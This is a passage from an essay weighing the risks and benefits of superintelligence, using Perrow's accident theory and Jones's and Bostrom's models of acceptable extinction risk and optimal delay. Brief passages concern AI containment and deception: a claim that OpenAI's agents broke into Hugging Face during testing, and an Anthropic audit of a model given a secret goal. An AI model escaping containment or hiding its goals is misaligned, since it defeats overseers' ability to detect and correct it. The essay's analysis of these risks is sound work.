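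Complexity still matters to this argument, but for a different reason than in a reactor. An AI is too complex for engineers to read its goals from the numbers inside it, so they have to infer those goals from its behaviour, as the operators at Three Mile Island had to infer the coolant level.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the risk depends on how carefully companies train and inspect their models, and that the right choices can make it very small. Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* objects that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Amodei's position resembles that of the Berkeley researchers who studied aircraft carriers, and it has the same difficulty, since AI companies lack the stable, well-understood technology that carrier crews have. Slowing down would make AI technology only a little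 more stable.

### The victims and the missing record

The system to judge consists of the AI, its computers, the networks it can reach and the people who act on its advice. Operators could not follow all the reasoning of an AI that outperforms them, so the system's interactions would be as complex as any that Perrow considered.

How tightly coupled a superintelligent AI would be depends on how fast it improves. If engineers need months to build each better model, they have time to examine it. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for an AI designing its own successor. If an AI can do this in days, a flaw may pass through several generations before anyone finds it. In Perrow's terms, Amodei's proposed speed limit would loosen the coupling.

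The worst accident would kill all of the roughly 8.3 billion people alive and prevent any later generation. At 100 million births a year, about a trillion more people would otherwise be born over the next 10,000 years. The fourth-party victims Perrow had in mind would be born and then suffer from contamination, whereas these people would never exist. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a loss. If it is, the loss from extinction is far greater than the deaths alone.

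There can be no record of accidents before the first superintelligence exists, and the 3/*n* rule gives no limit when *n* is zero. Ten years with one superintelligence and no disaster would show only that the yearly chance of a disaster was below about 26 per cent. Nobody could record the accident people fear most, because nobody would survive it.

Experts can offer only opinions about the risk from superintelligent AI. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) cites a 2016 survey that asked machine-learning researchers about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median estimates were a 5 per cent chance of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction, and a 20 per cent chance of an "extremely good" one. The median for an extremely bad outcome was also 5 per cent in a larger survey in 2023.

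Perrow's second chart gives little guidance on what to do with such a number, because he had no rule for disasters that are enormous but unlikely. Read literally, the chart would put anything with the faintest chance of ending humanity at the far end of the axis, and the decision would then have to depend on the cost of alternatives.

### How much narrower AI could do

Supporters of a ban say the loss would be modest. In a press release, *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Future of Life Institute claims that AI tools could help people flourish and solve pressing problems without superintelligence. There is some evidence for this. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers but can do little except drive. AlphaFold has helped biologists all over the world, though it can only predict the shapes of proteins.

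It is much less certain that tools like these could cure ageing or most cancers. General-purpose models also make it hard to separate tools from work towards superintelligence, because the same model may help a chemist design a drug and an engineer design a better model. The Statement defines superintelligence by what it could do, which a regulator can measure only after somebody has built it. A limit on chips would be easier to enforce but would also stop some useful AI that is nowhere near superintelligence. The ban that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would therefore stop more useful AI than the Statement's would.

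Superintelligence might not deliver its medical benefits quickly either. Bostrom himself expects near-superintelligent AI not to reduce death rates much at first, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then take years to reach most patients. Much of this delay would remain even if a superintelligence discovered the treatment.

### Jones on growth and extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much risk of extinction the benefits of AI could justify. In his simplest model, society runs an AI that makes everyone richer each year but might also kill everyone. According to Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, it should keep the AI running until

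*v*(*c*\*) = *g*/*δ*

Here *g* is the yearly growth in consumption that the AI provides and *δ* is the yearly chance that it ends humanity. Consumption per person is *c*, and *c*\* is the level at which society should stop. The value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is *v*(*c*) = *u*(*c*)/(*u*′(*c*) × *c*), where *u*(*c*) is the wellbeing a person gets from consuming *c* and *u*′(*c*) is the extra wellbeing from consuming slightly more. Americans value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so *v* is now about 6.

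Suppose the AI adds 10 per cent a year to consumption but has a 2 per cent yearly chance of killing everyone. With *v* at 6, the expected loss from another year of use is equivalent to 2 × 6, or 12 per cent of a year's consumption. This exceeds the 10 per cent gain, so society should stop at once. If the risk is 1 per cent, the loss is 6 per cent and society should carry on. But *v* rises as people get richer, because extra money matters less to them, and society should stop when *v* reaches 10.

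How soon that happens depends on how fast the value of extra income falls. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, *v* reaches 10 only after 40 years, when people are 55 times richer. By then the total risk of extinction has reached 33 per cent. If an extra dollar is worth only a quarter as much to someone twice as rich, society should stop after four and a half years, when incomes are 57 per cent higher and the total risk has reached 4 per cent.

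Jones also considered an AI that might kill everyone on the day it starts and is safe afterwards. Without it, consumption grows by 2 per cent a year and 1 per cent of people die each year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Value of an extra dollar to someone twice as rich | AI raises growth to 10 per cent | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About a half | 35% | 57% |
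| A quarter | 4.9% | 29% |
| An eighth | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the lower two rows, wellbeing has a ceiling. With Jones's figures, the middle row implies that infinite wealth would make an average American's life only a sixth better, so even an AI that provided it immediately would justify a risk of only 7 per cent. If the value falls by exactly half, infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction, a result Jones found "unappealing". The lower rows are therefore the more sensible guide.

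The middle row's 4.9 per cent is almost the same as the researchers' median guess. Faster growth alone would barely justify the gamble, and the case for it rests mostly on medicine. Jones compared AI with no AI, but the relevant comparison is with narrower AI. If narrower AI had already halved the death rate, his equations would allow a risk of only about 4 per cent in the middle row, instead of 29. If it had also raised growth to 5 per cent a year, the limit would be about 1.5 per cent. The cost of alternatives is as important here as it was for nuclear power, where the answer depended heavily on whether the alternative was gas or coal.

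Jones says his figures for yearly risk are "completely made up", and that he left out safety research and the possibility of waiting for a safer AI. He also treats a 10 per cent chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Perrow objected to risk assessments that ignore how deaths are distributed, and this is the most extreme example.

### Bostrom on the cost of waiting

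Bostrom's 2026 paper argues that giving up superintelligence would itself be deadly. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from disease and ageing, and a superintelligence might save nearly all of them. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal illness rather than to Russian roulette, which a person can safely decline to play.

He assumes that people now alive have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligent medicine, everyone would have the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and would live about 1,400 years. He counts only people who already exist. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, then launching it raises life expectancy when

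(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33 per cent.

This calculation allows only two choices, launching now or never. Bostrom then lets people wait while researchers make the AI safer, and the best time to wait is

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *p*₀ is the risk of catastrophe if they launch today and *r* is the rate at which safety research reduces it. The yearly death rate is *m*₀ before launch (1/40) and *m*₁ afterwards (1/1,400). If the formula gives a negative number, they should launch immediately. Roughly, people should wait as long as another year lowers the risk by more than the share of them who would die in that year. The formula gives these waiting times:

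| Risk if launched today | Research cuts the risk by 10 per cent a year | Research cuts the risk by 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 7 months |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 3.9 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 4.6 years |

In the slower column, launching after the full recommended wait still carries a 19 per cent chance of killing everyone. If research cut the risk by only 1 per cent a year, waiting would achieve so little that, by the formula, it would be better to launch at once at any risk up to 69 per cent.

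Some of Bostrom's later versions allow for people who care less about the distant future, or who would not risk the years they have for a chance of many more. These changes mostly favour somewhat longer waits. Giving extra weight to the old, the sick and the poor favours shorter ones, since they have less to lose and less time. He ends by suggesting that companies move quickly until they have a system capable of superintelligence, then pause for months or a few years before using it fully. Researchers would learn most during the pause because they could study the real system.

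That plan relies on developers keeping the finished system contained. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while OpenAI was still testing them. A superintelligence in a laboratory could be nearly as dangerous as a released one, so a pause after it is built may come too late.

The formula also exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It uses a death rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which corresponds to an average of 40 remaining years of life. But 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 per cent of the world's population. Even if superintelligence would have prevented all of these deaths, a ten-year delay would lose roughly 620 million lives, or about 7.5 per cent of humanity. Counting only people now alive, the delay would still be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points.

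The mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* an argument for accelerating AI and finds that position abhorrent in present circumstances. This is partly unfair to Bostrom, whose formula recommends waiting years when the risk is high and research is making progress. But it is reasonable to object to a calculation that leaves out everyone not yet born. Bostrom acknowledges the omission in a note to the version he posted online, where he writes that he had planned to analyse the question with future people included, and that other important factors would affect which timing is best overall.

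### Extinction, future people and delay

Extinction would also end every benefit that AI might have brought, as Critch and Krueger point out, and nobody could reverse it. A society that waits too long also suffers a permanent loss, because many people die during the delay. But the survivors can still change the policy, just as Belgium repealed its nuclear phase-out.

Future generations make this difference much larger. Suppose a trillion people will live over the next 10,000 years if humanity survives, and each of their lives counts as much as one today. Lowering the chance of extinction by one in 16,000 would then save as many lives, on average, as would be lost in a year's delay. In a 2003 paper, Bostrom himself argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile on this view if they made extinction less likely.

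Jones found one exception. If AI doubled how long people live, and the number of births stayed the same, every future generation would have twice as many years of life. Someone who counted all those years equally would accept up to a 50 per cent risk of extinction to get them. But this calculation compares launching now with never launching. If people could have the same long lives by waiting 20 years for a safer system, the delay would lose almost none of that benefit.

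Superintelligence might also prevent other catastrophes, such as a nuclear war or an engineered plague. Suppose these have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of ending humanity, and superintelligence would remove that danger. Waiting would then help future generations only while each year of research lowered the risk from AI by more than a tenth of a percentage point. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, compared the risk from AI with these other dangers and was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. Binder also warned that it is rational for selfish people to accept a higher risk than humanity should, which is a reason not to leave the decision to a few companies.

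The main dispute is therefore about how long to wait and who decides when the waiting ends. Tom Houlden added pauses to Jones's model in *The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk* (2024). After he corrected an error in his code in 2025, a pause was the best choice under some assumptions. Amodei thinks that even a year or two more before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn much from existing models. He adds that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, since the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them.

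Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Research could move to secret laboratories or to armed forces exempt from the rules. Chips could keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary ban could also become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. These are good reasons to include inspections, chips and military projects in any agreement and to set dates for reviewing it, but weaker reasons to have no agreement. As with autonomous weapons, a country that stops alone may let its rivals take the lead, but a rival would also gain nothing from an AI it could not control.

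### The comparison with nuclear power

Opponents of AI restrictions often point to nuclear power. The investor Marc Andreessen, whose firm has large stakes in AI companies, argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that blocking nuclear power in the name of precaution was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake of his lifetime. He thinks slowing AI would cause deaths too.

Andreessen is right that the benefits lost by banning a technology count against the ban. Germany closed nuclear reactors and burned more coal, which polluted the air its people breathed. A government would repeat part of that mistake if it banned superintelligence without considering the patients superintelligence might have cured. The German example applies best to the ban that Yudkowsky and Soares want, because that ban would also hold back narrower AI that is already saving lives.

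The comparison is much weaker when applied to superintelligence alone. Kharecha and Hansen estimated the lives saved by electricity that reactors had already generated, whereas any estimate of the lives superintelligence would save is a forecast. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so abandoning it would be more like cancelling a proposed reactor than shutting down working ones, as Germany and Japan did. Cancelling a proposed reactor gives up much less. Superintelligence also lacks the long accident record that reactors have.

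The largest difference is that humanity survived the reactor accidents, and reactors could have had many more without becoming as deadly as coal. Nobody can make a similar comparison for extinction, because it could happen only once and no benefits would follow.

### A ban that could end

| Question | Superintelligence built with present methods | Narrower AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| What is the system? | The AI, its computers, and every network and person it can reach | The tool and whatever it controls |
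| How complex is it? | Beyond its operators' understanding | Varies, but engineers can test each use |
| How tightly coupled? | Very tight if AI quickly designs its own successors | Varies with the use |
| Who could die? | Everyone, leaving no future generations | From nobody to thousands |
| Cost of doing without | Disputed: enormous if only superintelligence can cure ageing, much smaller if narrower AI can or if the wait is short | Often high |
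| Verdict | Abandon until tests show that it is safe enough | Judge each use separately |

This verdict is less certain than the one on AI launch authority, because both the danger and the benefit are forecasts. Someone who puts the chance of extinction far below 1 per cent and doubts that narrower AI could achieve much in medicine might reasonably prefer restrictions like Amodei's. Going ahead would be hard to justify for someone who puts the chance at 5 per cent, unless they expected huge medical benefits that no narrower system could provide.

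A ban of this kind needs clearer conditions for lifting it than the Statement offers. Scientists might not reach "broad scientific consensus" for decades if nobody agrees what would count as evidence. Governments could instead name tests in advance, as the biologists did with their bacteria. One possible test is to give a model a secret goal and see whether independent researchers can discover it. Anthropic tried this in 2025 with four teams. Three found the goal, and the fourth, which could talk to the model but not examine its training data or internal workings, did not.
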